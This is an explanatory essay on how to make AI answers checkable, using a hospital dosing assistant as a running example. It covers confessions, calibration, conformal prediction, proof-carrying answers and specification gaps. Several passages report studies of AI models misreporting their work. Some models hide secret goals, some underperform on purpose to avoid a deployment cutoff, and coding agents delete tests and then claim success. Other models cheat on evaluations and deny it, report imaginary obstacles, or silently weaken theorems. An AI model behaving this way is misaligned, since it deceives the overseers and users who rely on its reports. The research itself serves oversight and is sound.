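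A confession that reports no problems is much harder to confirm, because the grader would have to check the entire answer, which is the problem that confessions were supposed to avoid. OpenAI also reports that when the model failed to confess, it was usually confused about the instructions or unaware of its mistake. This is reassuring about deliberate lying, but less so for the nurse. If MedModel 3 misremembers the rule as 40 milligrams per kilogram, it will recommend 800 milligrams, and its confession won't mention the mistake.

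Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved round of training. When the model had behaved well, training changed little, since the model already rarely accused itself falsely. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say outright that it had failed an objective, where before it had often said it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50% and so has a reason to fail on purpose. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it wanted to stay under the limit.

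The same article compares confessions with reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In many tests, a monitor given the confession did worse than one given the chain of thought, though adding the confession sometimes helped. The tests mostly asked whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which confessions are not designed to report. Barak and colleagues also concede that a model may answer honestly about the rules on its list and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. But confessions still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought.

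Training a model to make small admissions can lead it to make much larger ones. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, wrote 385 school-level questions and used each twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the resulting 770 short dialogues, in which the user asks whether the previous answer was true and the model always replies honestly. They then gave the model long tasks with a second goal that it was told to keep confidential. For example, while arranging a conference, it had to book only American Airlines flights, although these cost far more.

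When questioned, the original model always denied having a secret goal. The retrained model almost always admitted it, and rarely claimed one when it had none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret goals it admitted with the share of admissions that were true, was 0.98, up from 0. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. But the secret goals were written in the model's instructions, so it only had to repeat text it could see. Goals picked up in training might be harder for a model to describe. The retraining also didn't make the model less likely to carry out the secret goal.

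### Labels the model writes as it goes

The essay *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* proposes that models label their text while writing it, whereas a confession comes after the answer. It builds on *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, a paper that tested a method called conditional training. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, puts a "good" or "bad" label around each sentence or line of code in the training data. The model learns to predict the labels along with the words. When someone uses the model, the software starts the reply with the "good" label and sets the probability of the "bad" one to zero. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than deleting the bad text from the training data.

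The essay proposes extending the labels to categories such as deceit, anger and power-seeking. Software could block some categories entirely and allow others in particular settings, such as anger in fiction. It could also record the probability the model gave to the deceit label before setting that probability to zero. If the recorded probability jumped from 0.1% to 30% in the middle of a sentence about the child's dose, the hospital would have a warning that the finished text doesn't show.

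The labels can only be as good as the classifier, which would learn what deceit looks like from human writing. The essay acknowledges that skilled attackers could probably find text the classifier misjudges, and that a very advanced system might misbehave in ways that fit no existing category. Changing the categories means repeating an expensive part of training. A sincere mistake would get no deceit label, so the misremembered 40 milligrams per kilogram would pass here too.

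### When nobody rewards the report

Confession training rewards honest reports directly. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when training instead rewards only the answer. Their main task was an arithmetic puzzle that required combining four numbers to reach a target. They started with Qwen2.5, a small model with 1.5 billion weights that already tended to admit when it had failed, and trained it 20 times by the same procedure, rewarding only correct solutions.

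The 20 versions were about equally good at the puzzle, solving between 34% and 49% of the problems, but one version admitted only 26% of its failures and another admitted 90%. In a separate comparison, Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which slightly alters the rounding, and the share of admitted failures ranged from 19% to 85%. The same kind of rounding error that makes an answer hard to repeat can, over a whole training run, help determine whether a model admits its mistakes.

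The model's admissions of failure depended partly on layout. In its earlier training, a blank line came before each admission. When Feng and colleagues inserted a blank line after a failed attempt, the model admitted failure more often and more consistently. Adding a message that the answer was wrong did not make its admissions more consistent.

A control experiment suggests that the instability comes from what training leaves unspecified. When the phrase "Thanks for the question" appeared in the training examples with no rule for when to use it, some versions never used it and others used it 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 versions followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Discouraging the model from drifting away from its starting behaviour on failed attempts also cut the variation in admissions by about half, but it made the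 1.5-billion-weight model somewhat worse at solving puzzles.

These were small models on artificial tasks, though a model with 32 billion weights also varied widely. Smaller tests with two other model families, Gemma and Phi, didn't show the same spread. If the effect occurs in commercial models, a hospital couldn't assume that the next version of MedModel 3 would report its failures as often as the current one, even if both had identical test scores. The rate of honest reporting would need to be measured again for each new fingerprint.

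Models in real use misreport their work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. One agent marked a set of tests as converted, with a green tick, after deleting one that it couldn't convert. Its reasoning mentioned the deletion, but its summary didn't. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran five leading models 475 times each on hacking tasks, and all five cheated in some runs. When the institute asked them about it, they both described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning didn't always help, because the amount a model writes isn't fixed, and some had written hardly any at the step where they cheated.

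Developers have begun to treat such reports as a condition for release. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of how it reported its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately which actions it had or hadn't taken. The problem has continued in later models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the models it released in November were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

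A model can also report limits that don't exist. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed the model reporting obstacles that were imaginary or that it had caused itself. A nurse who reads "The formulary didn't load" in a model's output would probably take it as honest, but it needs checking against the tool log like any other claim.

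### Declining to answer

A model can report that it is uncertain about a drug dose, but training often discourages this. OpenAI notes that some datasets reward a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing never lowers the score. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is more than 75%. The penalty therefore sets how sure the model should be before it answers, and a hospital would want a high penalty for children's doses.

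The model also has to detect when information is missing. A search tool usually returns the closest passages it can find, even when none contains the answer. Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the relevant passages from a collection of 21 million, then gave models either the usual irrelevant results or a one-sentence refusal from the tool. The refusal raised the average abstention rate from 23% to 97% for two Qwen3 models, and from 28% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Wrong answers fell by almost as much as abstentions rose.

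The stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, instead answered from memory, and the refusal raised their abstention by only two points. An instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer puts before every question, raised it by 16 points. Answering from memory may be reasonable for a model that knows a lot, but a hospital that requires every dose to come from the formulary would have to say so in the system prompt. Another model, Search-R1, ignored the refusal and made up search results.

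Selvendran's refusals came from an ideal tool that always detected a missing answer. Realistic detectors did much worse, and for models that followed refusals, the detector limited performance. For some missing-information problems, the easiest improvement may be a formulary that reports clearly when it has no matching entry.

### A standard format for uncertainty

The hospital's software needs the model's uncertainty in a fixed format to act on it, for example by sending a question to a pharmacist. *MARC*, an Internet-Draft (c4tz, 2026), proposes such a format. At each decision, the system picks one of seven actions: answer, ask for clarification, retrieve evidence, use a tool, think further, abstain, or escalate to a person. It then writes a record. The draft's example would fit the case of a nurse who asks for a dose without giving the child's weight.

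| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `pre_capability` | 0.41 | How well the system expects to handle the request, judged before it settles on an answer |
| `uncertainty` | Ambiguity 0.78, missing evidence 0.22, capability limit 0.18, conflicting evidence 0.05, safety 0 | How serious each source of doubt is; the scores need not add up to 1 |
| `primary_source` | `ambiguity` | The doubt that matters most for the decision |
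| `selected_action` | `CLARIFY` | What the system will do |
| `post_answer_confidence` | `null` | Chance that the answer is right; empty because there is no answer yet |
| `confidence_band` | `low` | A rough level to show to users |
| `confidence_target` | `direct_answer_suitability` | What the level refers to; here, whether to answer directly at all |
| `recommended_next_step` | "ask one clarifying question" | What should happen next |

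The field for the source of doubt is probably the most useful one, because a nurse who sees only "low confidence" doesn't know what to do. Missing evidence calls for a search, and a capability limit may call for a pharmacist. Under the draft, models should preferably describe the task, as in "the request is ambiguous", and avoid phrases like "I feel unsure".

A program can check that such a record is well formed and reject, for example, one that gives an answer without a confidence score. It can't tell whether the score is right, so a record that recommends 800 milligrams with a confidence of 0.95 would pass whether or not that confidence is justified. The draft describes a record as an assertion, not proof, and states that following the format doesn't make a model accurate or calibrated. Each operator also sets its own thresholds, so "high" confidence might mean that 95% of answers are right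 in one system and 70% in another. This version of the draft was due to expire on 4 November 2026.

### Measuring stated confidence

To find out what a system's "90%" is worth, the hospital needs many answers with known outcomes. It sorts them into groups, or bins, by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with the share of right answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

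ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy of b − average confidence of b|,

where the sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number.

Suppose MedModel 3 gave 100 answers tagged 90%, of which 72 were right, and 100 tagged 60%, of which 58 were right. The gaps are 0.18 and 0.02, and each bin holds half of the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.10. This average doesn't show that most of the error comes from the 90% tag, which is far too high. The 60% tag is about right, and its small gap could easily be chance. The hospital could correct the 90% tag by displaying 72% in its place, as long as the model and the mix of questions stay the same.

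A low calibration error doesn't make the tags useful. The model got 130 of the 200 answers right, so if it had tagged every answer 65%, its calibration error would have been zero. But the nurse couldn't have used those tags to tell the stronger answers from the weaker ones. The original tags did separate them, even though their percentages were wrong.

Different ways of measuring a model's confidence can give different results. The model can write a number, or software can read the probabilities of the tokens it chose, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. c4tz cites evidence that models in high-stakes reasoning tasks often judge their own knowledge poorly. The draft also cites evidence that a model's confidence can shift once it has committed to an answer or can see its earlier output. This is one reason MARC asks for an estimate both before and after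 the answer. The draft advises against showing users percentages that haven't been calibrated for the task, because the display can affect how much people rely on the answer.

### From a score to a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses confidence scores to produce a list of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the list contains the right one. The guarantee holds even if the scores are badly calibrated. Suppose the hospital wants the list to contain the right answer 90% of the time. It collects a calibration set of 99 dosing questions with known answers.

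1. For each question, the software finds the probability the model gave to the correct dose and subtracts it from 1. If the correct dose had a probability of 70%, the score is 0.30.
2. It sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the threshold. Suppose this is 0.85.
3. For each new question, it lists every dose with a score of at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 15%.

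If the model gives 300 milligrams a probability of 70%, 250 milligrams 20% and 800 milligrams 4%, the list contains 300 and 250.

The promise follows from counting. If the new question is of the same kind as the other 99, the score of its correct dose is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the correct dose is on the list. For *n* calibration questions and an allowed miss rate α, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

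The promise holds even for a poor model, because the model produces longer lists. A list of eight doses at least shows the nurse that the model can't narrow down the answer. But the argument assumes that new questions resemble the old ones. The promise no longer holds if the provider changes the model, or if nurses begin to use the assistant only for difficult cases.

A long reply has too many possible wordings to list, so the method filters claims instead. Software splits each calibration reply into separate claims and gives each a confidence score. Experts mark the false claims, and the software records the highest score among each reply's false claims, or zero if there are none. With 99 replies, the 90th of these numbers is again the threshold. The software then deletes every claim in a new reply that scores at or below the threshold, and at least 90% of the filtered replies will contain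 no false claims.

The filter can also delete true claims. Suppose a reply says to give 300 milligrams (confidence 0.95), to wait at least four hours before the next dose (0.90), and to ask a doctor first if the child has liver disease (0.60). With a threshold of 0.70, the filter deletes the warning. Everything left is true, and the promise holds, but the reply is more dangerous for some children.

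The promise is also an average over all the questions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions are routine and 100 concern children with liver disease. If the list contains the right dose for 855 of the routine questions and 45 of the others, it meets the promised 90% overall, but the rate is 95% for the routine questions and 45% for children with liver disease. A tag that said "90% guaranteed" would badly mislead a nurse treating one of those children.

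The hospital could calibrate separately for children with liver disease, and the promise would then hold for them as a group. Each group needs its own set of questions with known answers, at least nine for a 90% promise and 99 for a 99% promise. At these minimums, the threshold is the highest score in the set, so the lists tend to be long. The hospital could divide the groups further by age, weight and other medicines, but it would run out of past cases long before it reached a group containing only this child.

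## The case for answers that carry their own proof

Calibration shows how often answers like this one turn out right, but for some questions a model can supply evidence about the particular answer. It attaches a certificate that a short program uses to check the answer. If the check succeeds, the answer is right, whether it came from MedModel 3, a cheaper substitute or a stranger's laptop, and whether or not the model is honest. The user needs no fingerprint of the weights, trusted chip or record of past performance. An inference proof, by contrast, shows only that the right model computed the answer, which may still be wrong.

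The idea is older than language models. In 1997 George Necula described proof-carrying code, a method for running programs from untrusted sources. The producer does the hard work of finding a proof that the program obeys a safety rule, such as never reading memory outside its own area, and attaches the proof to the program. The receiving computer checks the proof before running anything. *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) summarizes this pattern as an untrusted producer and a trusted checker. If someone alters the program on the way, the computer won't run it unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered program also obeys the rule. The proof covers only that rule, so a program that never leaves its own memory could still calculate the wrong dose.

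### Three lines that settle an answer

Suppose a student asks a model for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the largest whole number that divides both. The model answers 53 and adds three lines:

- 212 = 4 × 53
- 159 = 3 × 53
- 212 − 159 = 53

The first two lines show that 53 divides both numbers. The last line rules out anything larger, because a number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, which is 53. The student can check all of this with a pencil, without knowing how the model found the answer.

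*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) uses a general version of this check. Given two numbers *a* and *b*, the model supplies their claimed greatest common divisor *y* and two integers *u* and *v*. The program confirms that *y* divides both *a* and *b*, and that *ua* + *vb* = *y*. In the student's case, *u* is 1 and *v* is −1. For 46 and 39, *y* is 1, *u* is −11 and *v* is 13, since −506 + 507 = 1. Finding *u* and *v* for this pair takes five rounds of division, while the check takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions for numbers of any size.

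No wrong answer can pass the check. If the model output 106 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the check would fail because 106 doesn't divide 159. An answer of 1 would pass the divisibility test, since 1 divides everything, but 212 and 159 are both multiples of 53, so 212*u* + 159*v* is always a multiple of 53 and can't equal 1 for any integers *u* and *v*.

In this example the model sends one message and the program decides whether to accept it. An interactive proof, which Goldwasser and others introduced in 1985, lets a prover and a verifier exchange several messages. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier has to work quickly, but it can choose its questions at random. Amit and colleagues define completeness and soundness in terms of the answer itself. Completeness means that an honest prover can always get a correct answer accepted. Soundness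 means that no prover can get a wrong answer accepted with a probability above *s*, the soundness error.

In a standard illustration, a prover tells a colour-blind verifier that two balls differ in colour. The verifier holds the balls behind its back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether it swapped them. A prover who sees a difference can always answer correctly. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and the probability of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million. In the greatest common divisor check, *s* is zero.

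Soundness holds for every prover and every question, even when the prover has read the verifier's code. It therefore holds for any future model.

### Training a model to prove its answers

Completeness means that some prover can convince the verifier, but a given language model may give a correct answer and be unable to prove it. Amit and colleagues measure a model's ability to prove its answers as Verifiability, the share of questions for which the model gives an answer and then convinces the verifier. People write the verifier by hand, prove that it is sound, and leave it unchanged during training. Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train what they call a Self-Proving model.

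In Transcript Learning, the model learns to imitate correct answers paired with proofs that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces those the verifier accepts. The second method needs no example proofs, but a model whose proofs are never accepted has nothing to learn from, so it makes sense to begin with Transcript Learning.

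Amit and colleagues tested both methods on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000, using a very small model with 6.3 million weights. They evaluated the model on 1,000 pairs it had not seen in training.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
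| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate steps come from Euclid's algorithm, the usual method for finding the certificate. Including them helped most, and each of those training runs took about 75 minutes on one graphics card, while the run with verifier feedback took a month and four days. The models also proved answers for pairs of numbers that needed more steps than the examples had shown, so they had learned to do more than copy the algorithm's first few lines.

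The 98.8% in the second row is average accuracy, while the proof check applies to each answer. Of 1,000 answers, 603 pass the check, and all 603 are right. The other 397 include all 12 wrong answers and 385 right ones that the model failed to prove, so a failed check in that row is weak evidence of a mistake. In the last row, only 40 answers fail, and 14 of them are wrong. A failed check becomes stronger evidence of a mistake as the model gets better at proving its right answers.

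The check also stays valid when the questions change, unlike the guarantee of conformal prediction. If users began to send much larger numbers, the 96% could fall sharply and users would get fewer proved answers, but the verifier would still never accept a wrong divisor.

The experiment is a proof of concept on a problem that any computer can already solve exactly. Each new kind of question needs its own verifier and, with current methods, its own trained model. Training models against a verifier is much more common than giving users proofs. Amit and colleagues note that a variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is now widely used on full-scale language models. A model trained this way may be right more often, but its users get a certificate only if someone also checks the answer they receive.

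### When the verifier is a model too

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the example of checking a program against a plain-language description that is impractical to turn into a formal specification. One response is to train the verifier as well. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil et al., 2021) proposed a game in which a prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a particular answer, right or wrong, while the verifier tries to decide correctly. Anil and colleagues hoped for a way of communicating that, "if not mathematically sound", would still make the pair more reliable than the verifier alone.

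Testing a trained verifier gives a much weaker guarantee than proving soundness. Soundness means that no prover can succeed with a wrong answer, and a few lines of algebra prove it for the greatest common divisor. For a trained verifier, developers can only measure how often it accepted wrong answers from the provers and examples they tried. A verifier that accepts one bad program in 1,000 from today's provers might accept far more from a prover that has learned which bad programs it accepts.

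Hammond and Adam-Day also found a theoretical flaw in the original game. They constructed a problem that has a valid proof system, but playing the game optimally is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding one. Their own protocols allow more rounds of questions, or a second prover to cross-examine, and can in theory handle harder problems. They distinguish between training the verifier to be right on average and training it to do well in the worst case. Worst-case training is closer to soundness, but the training data contain only a finite number of cases, and a determined prover may find much worse ones.

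*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical definitions assume a verifier that carries out every check exactly, which neither a trained model nor a tired person does.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

A proof assistant such as Lean extends the fixed verifier from one type of question to any claim someone can state in its language. Users have to trust only its kernel, a comparatively small program that checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic. The check is the same whether a person, a model or a random search found the steps.

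The largest demonstration so far is the complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic released in September 2026. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* above 2. After Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap about two months into checking, and Wiles took another year to repair it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a team of Claude agents wrote the Lean version in about eleven days, using about six billion output tokens. It follows the established argument and contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. People occasionally set priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

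Nobody could read 13 million lines with care, so the value of the result depends on how the team checked it.

1. During the work, a platform checked each theorem separately and took the theorems it relied on as given. This was not enough by itself. If theorem A relied on B and B relied on A, both would pass and neither would be proved.
2. The team then recompiled everything and built it as a single project. The build fails if any step is missing, or if the final theorem rests on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
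3. A separate tool, comparator, confirmed that the proved statement is exactly the one in a short reference file, and ran the whole proof through the kernel again.
4. Another program, nanoda, which reimplements the kernel in a different programming language, accepted every part. A bug would have to affect both kernels in the same way to let a false step through.

People still have to read the statement. If a typo had restricted the theorem to values of *n* both above and below 2, the theorem would be trivially true because no such *n* exists, and a proof of a few lines would pass all of these checks. In this case the statement is short, and the build also derives the version already in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean.

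Anyone who wants to use the intermediate results has more to read, because the proof contains theorems named after Ribet, Mazur and others only in the restricted forms that the argument needs. The project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems and states that the work "has not been refereed as mathematics". The kernel establishes that the theorem is true, but the uncommented machine-written files give mathematicians little help in understanding why. Anthropic itself says that a formal proof shouldn't replace an explanation that people can follow.

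The tool that displays the result can also mislead. In the same month, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean 4.33.1 marking a proof of the theorem only a few lines long as correct. The proof exploited a function that extracts part of a text. For an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled program gave the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. The proof used an option that accepts the result of compiled code without a proof, which Lean listed as an extra axiom among the proof's assumptions. A reader who saw only the tick would have missed this, but could have caught it by comparing the list with the three standard axioms. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within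 five days.

### Proofs about programs that AI writes

Proofs matter more to most people when they are about software, such as the dose calculator that MedModel 3 calls. A proof can cover every weight the calculator accepts, not just the ones someone tested.

Until recently, proving ordinary software correct took too much work to be practical. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a researcher who works on verified compilers. The essay describes Claude Opus 4.6 writing a 7,800-line proof about part of a compiler in about four days. A comparable proof had taken the researcher several months by hand. The model compiled each attempt, read the errors and tried again, often overnight without supervision.

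Benchmarks also show that writing the proof is becoming less of an obstacle. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. Success ranged from 27% in Lean to 82% in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. *AxDafny* (2026) reported a system that verified 725 of the 782 programs (92.7%) in another collection, DafnyBench. The two collections set different tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

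The essay argues that the user of a verified program has to trust only the specification and the proof checker. It also warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove.

### Certificates for quotations, numbers and claims

Some parts of a language model's answer can be checked much as theorems and programs can, even though most answers are neither. Quotations are the most familiar example. Invented cases have been a persistent problem in legal citations, and work on them has settled on a natural order of checks. Under the rules in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a checker first confirms that the case exists and has the right name. If either check fails, it rejects every quotation attributed to the case. Otherwise, it checks whether the quoted words appear in the source, and then whether the source supports the point.

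Even the middle step needs some care. *GRACE* (2026), a project on Canadian law, found that its model often joined the opening words of a provision to one of its later paragraphs and left out the text between. Lawyers consider this legitimate, but a simple search for the whole quotation would report it as invented, so the project also searches for each fragment separately. However, this method can accept a quotation that reverses the source's meaning. Suppose a formulary reads "Give 15 mg per kg. Do not give to children with liver disease." A model could quote "Give 15 mg per kg … to children with liver disease", and the search would find both fragments word for word.

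Fixed rules can still do much of the checking. In *CiteAnchor* (2026), which compares citations with records such as publishers' databases, rules alone settled 2,692 of 3,356 citations (80%), and a language model judged the rest. A model or a person still has to decide the final question of whether a passage supports a claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) had to tell its model explicitly not to accept a case merely because it dealt with the right topic, and to check that the cited page supports the specific claim.

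Numbers are easier to check. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a World Bank proposal (Solatorio, 2025), has the model link each figure to a database record. The software that displays the answer compares the two under a stated rule, such as one that allows rounding, and marks the figures that match. Unmarked figures count as unverified. Because the software adds the marks, the model can't forge them. This would catch an error that the model's own reports missed in the earlier example. If MedModel 3 mistakenly gives the rule as 40 milligrams per kilogram and links it to the formulary, which has 15, the figure gets no mark. But a figure copied correctly from the wrong drug's entry would still get a mark.

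*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies Lean to the steps around a language model. It attempts only computational verification, which shows that an output meets a stated rule given its inputs, and distinguishes this from semantic verification, which would show that a diagnosis is correct.

One of its examples concerns a patient whose kidneys clear 22 millilitres of blood per minute. A system recommends a drug and claims that this value is within the permitted range, but the drug label it retrieved contradicts that claim. The system still reports that 95% of its recommendation has support, a score that does not reveal the contradiction in the one claim that matters. Koomullil's certificate counts contradictions separately and blocks the answer if they exceed a threshold. If 19 of 20 equally weighted claims have support and one conflicts with the label, the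 contradiction score is 5%, and a threshold of 2% would block the answer.

In a test on general-knowledge questions with planted contradictions, the method caught all of them and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of sound answers to catch them all. However, Lean proves only that the program added up the scores and applied the threshold correctly. A language model still splits the answer into claims and decides which passages contradict them, and Koomullil lists these judgements as assumptions on which the certificate depends. If the retrieved label is wrong and the model's output agrees with it, the system will not detect the error.

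### When the proof is valid and the specification is wrong

The main objection to all of these methods is that a certificate proves a formal statement, which may not express what the user meant. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls this difference the intent gap and argues that AI-written code has widened it enormously.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets it, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. The paper's collection of Dafny examples includes 182 in which the formal contract doesn't match the description it is paired with, and Dafny verifies the code in all 182.

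Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that "verified" can mean at least three things: the verifier accepted the program, the proof refers to the intended specification, or the specification captures what the user wanted. They reproduced a published method for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 short programming problems. The verifier, Dafny, accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs made no formal promise about their result, so Dafny had proved properties such as that the program would finish, but not that its output was right. Only 1.9% made a promise that referred to a definition in the separate specification.

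Some proofs outside the 1.9% may still be meaningful, because a useful promise written directly into the program would also fail this test. The original method also relied on examples to be run later, not on formal promises. It would be wrong, however, to report 99.1% as the share of programs proved correct.

Vempaty and colleagues then examined their own system, which releases a program only if its proof refers to the specification. On two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed tests the system had not been given. The most likely cause is a faulty specification, though it could also be a faulty test or an error in translating the program into its final language. At these rates, a dose calculator labelled "verified" would still need testing.

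Researchers' most direct reply is to test the specification before proving anything about it. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes earlier work in Lean that turns each test case into a small theorem about the specification. For a dose calculator, the specification should accept 300 milligrams for a 20-kilogram child and reject 800. A specification that requires only a positive dose would accept both, so it would fail the second test. But the tests can reveal only omissions that somebody thought to check for.

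Another reply is to translate the specification back into ordinary language. In claimcheck, one model describes the formal text without access to the original request, and a second model compares the description with the request. Withholding the request matters because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to interpret whatever comes next as sorting. Amster and colleagues scored the method by averaging the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected. It scored between 87.9% and 93.1% in four formal languages, compared with 79.6% to 84.0% for a single model given both texts. When the second model was also given the formal text, the advantage almost disappeared with the strongest model. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) makes a similar comparison clause by clause, in both directions, to find additions as well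 as omissions. These filters are useful, but they rely on a model's judgement, which the process was supposed to avoid.

People can also read the specification themselves. This is practical because a specification is often far shorter than the program or the proof, and experts can review it once and reuse it for years. But it isn't foolproof. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) examined a benchmark of verified code and found problems even in the reference specifications. Some of these problems came from the original request. For example, one task asked for dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy without making clear whether a single-digit month was acceptable, so two careful people could write different specifications and both be right.

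Nobody has formally defined a correct answer to other questions, such as what makes a leaflet clear for parents or how to balance a child's comfort against the risk of a side effect. The replies help when a specification is wrong or incomplete, but they help little when people disagree about what a correct answer is.

### How much of an answer can be certified

| Kind of answer | Example | What a program can check | What people still have to judge |
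|---|---|---|---|
| A result that is easy to test | The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 | The whole answer | Whether it was the right question |
| A theorem | Fermat's Last Theorem | Every step of the proof | The statement and the list of axioms |
| A program | A dose calculator | That it meets its specification for every input | Whether the specification is what the hospital needs |
| An answer from a document | The formulary's rule for paracetamol | That the source exists and contains the words and numbers | Whether the passage supports the claim and applies here |
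| Advice about a particular case | Whether this child should have paracetamol at all | Individual facts and calculations | Most of the answer |

The nurse's question spans the last three rows. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists write a specification that requires a dose of 15 milligrams per kilogram, at least four hours since the last dose, and no liver disease on record. MedModel 3 could then attach a certificate to its answer of 300 milligrams, containing the formulary entry, the recorded weight of 20 kilograms, the time of the last dose, the relevant part of the medical record and the multiplication. A program could check all of it in a fraction of a second, and would reject 800 milligrams regardless of which model suggested it. If someone had typed 20 kilograms for a child who weighs 12, the program would accept 300 milligrams, although the rule gives 180.

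It is also unclear why the hospital needs a model for this step. Amit and colleagues note that a verifier should do less work than an honest prover, since otherwise it could simply compute the answer itself. Finding the greatest common divisor of very large numbers, or a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, is much harder than checking it. But multiplying 15 by 20 is not much harder than checking the product, and an ordinary calculator can apply the pharmacists' rule once they have written it. A model would be more useful for noticing a remark about jaundice in a doctor's free-text notes that nobody recorded in the field for liver disease. It can quote any such remark it finds, and a program can confirm the quotation. But if it finds nothing, it can't provide a comparable certificate, because a program can't check that a page of notes contains no other reason for caution.

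## The case for testing instead of tags, and whether test results can be tied to an answer

When a certificate can't cover the whole answer, the nurse has to rely on how often the assistant is right. Sceptics of tagging think the hospital should have started with that measure, because reliability is a rate over many cases and a tag describes a single run. Suppose MedModel 3 gets 95% of children's doses right. For every 100 answers, the hospital receives 100 valid proofs that MedModel 3 produced them, but five of the doses are wrong and the hospital can't tell which ones from the proofs.

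### Trust from trials and records of use

People trust a medicine because researchers gave it to many patients and recorded what happened, and because doctors keep reporting side effects after it is approved. The seal on the box shows only that nobody has opened it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the goal should be well-placed trust, meaning trust in those who are competent, honest and reliable, rather than simply more trust. A valid signature on an AI's answer is evidence that the provider was honest about which model it ran, but not that the model is competent.

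NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) similarly argues that companies should have to prove that their AI systems perform as claimed, and keep proving it for as long as the systems are in use. It quotes a definition of certification as an independent body's statement that a system has met criteria set in advance, and concludes that certification requires an independent evaluation. It also cites a comment that audits before release are insufficient because they may miss how a system later behaves in particular settings.

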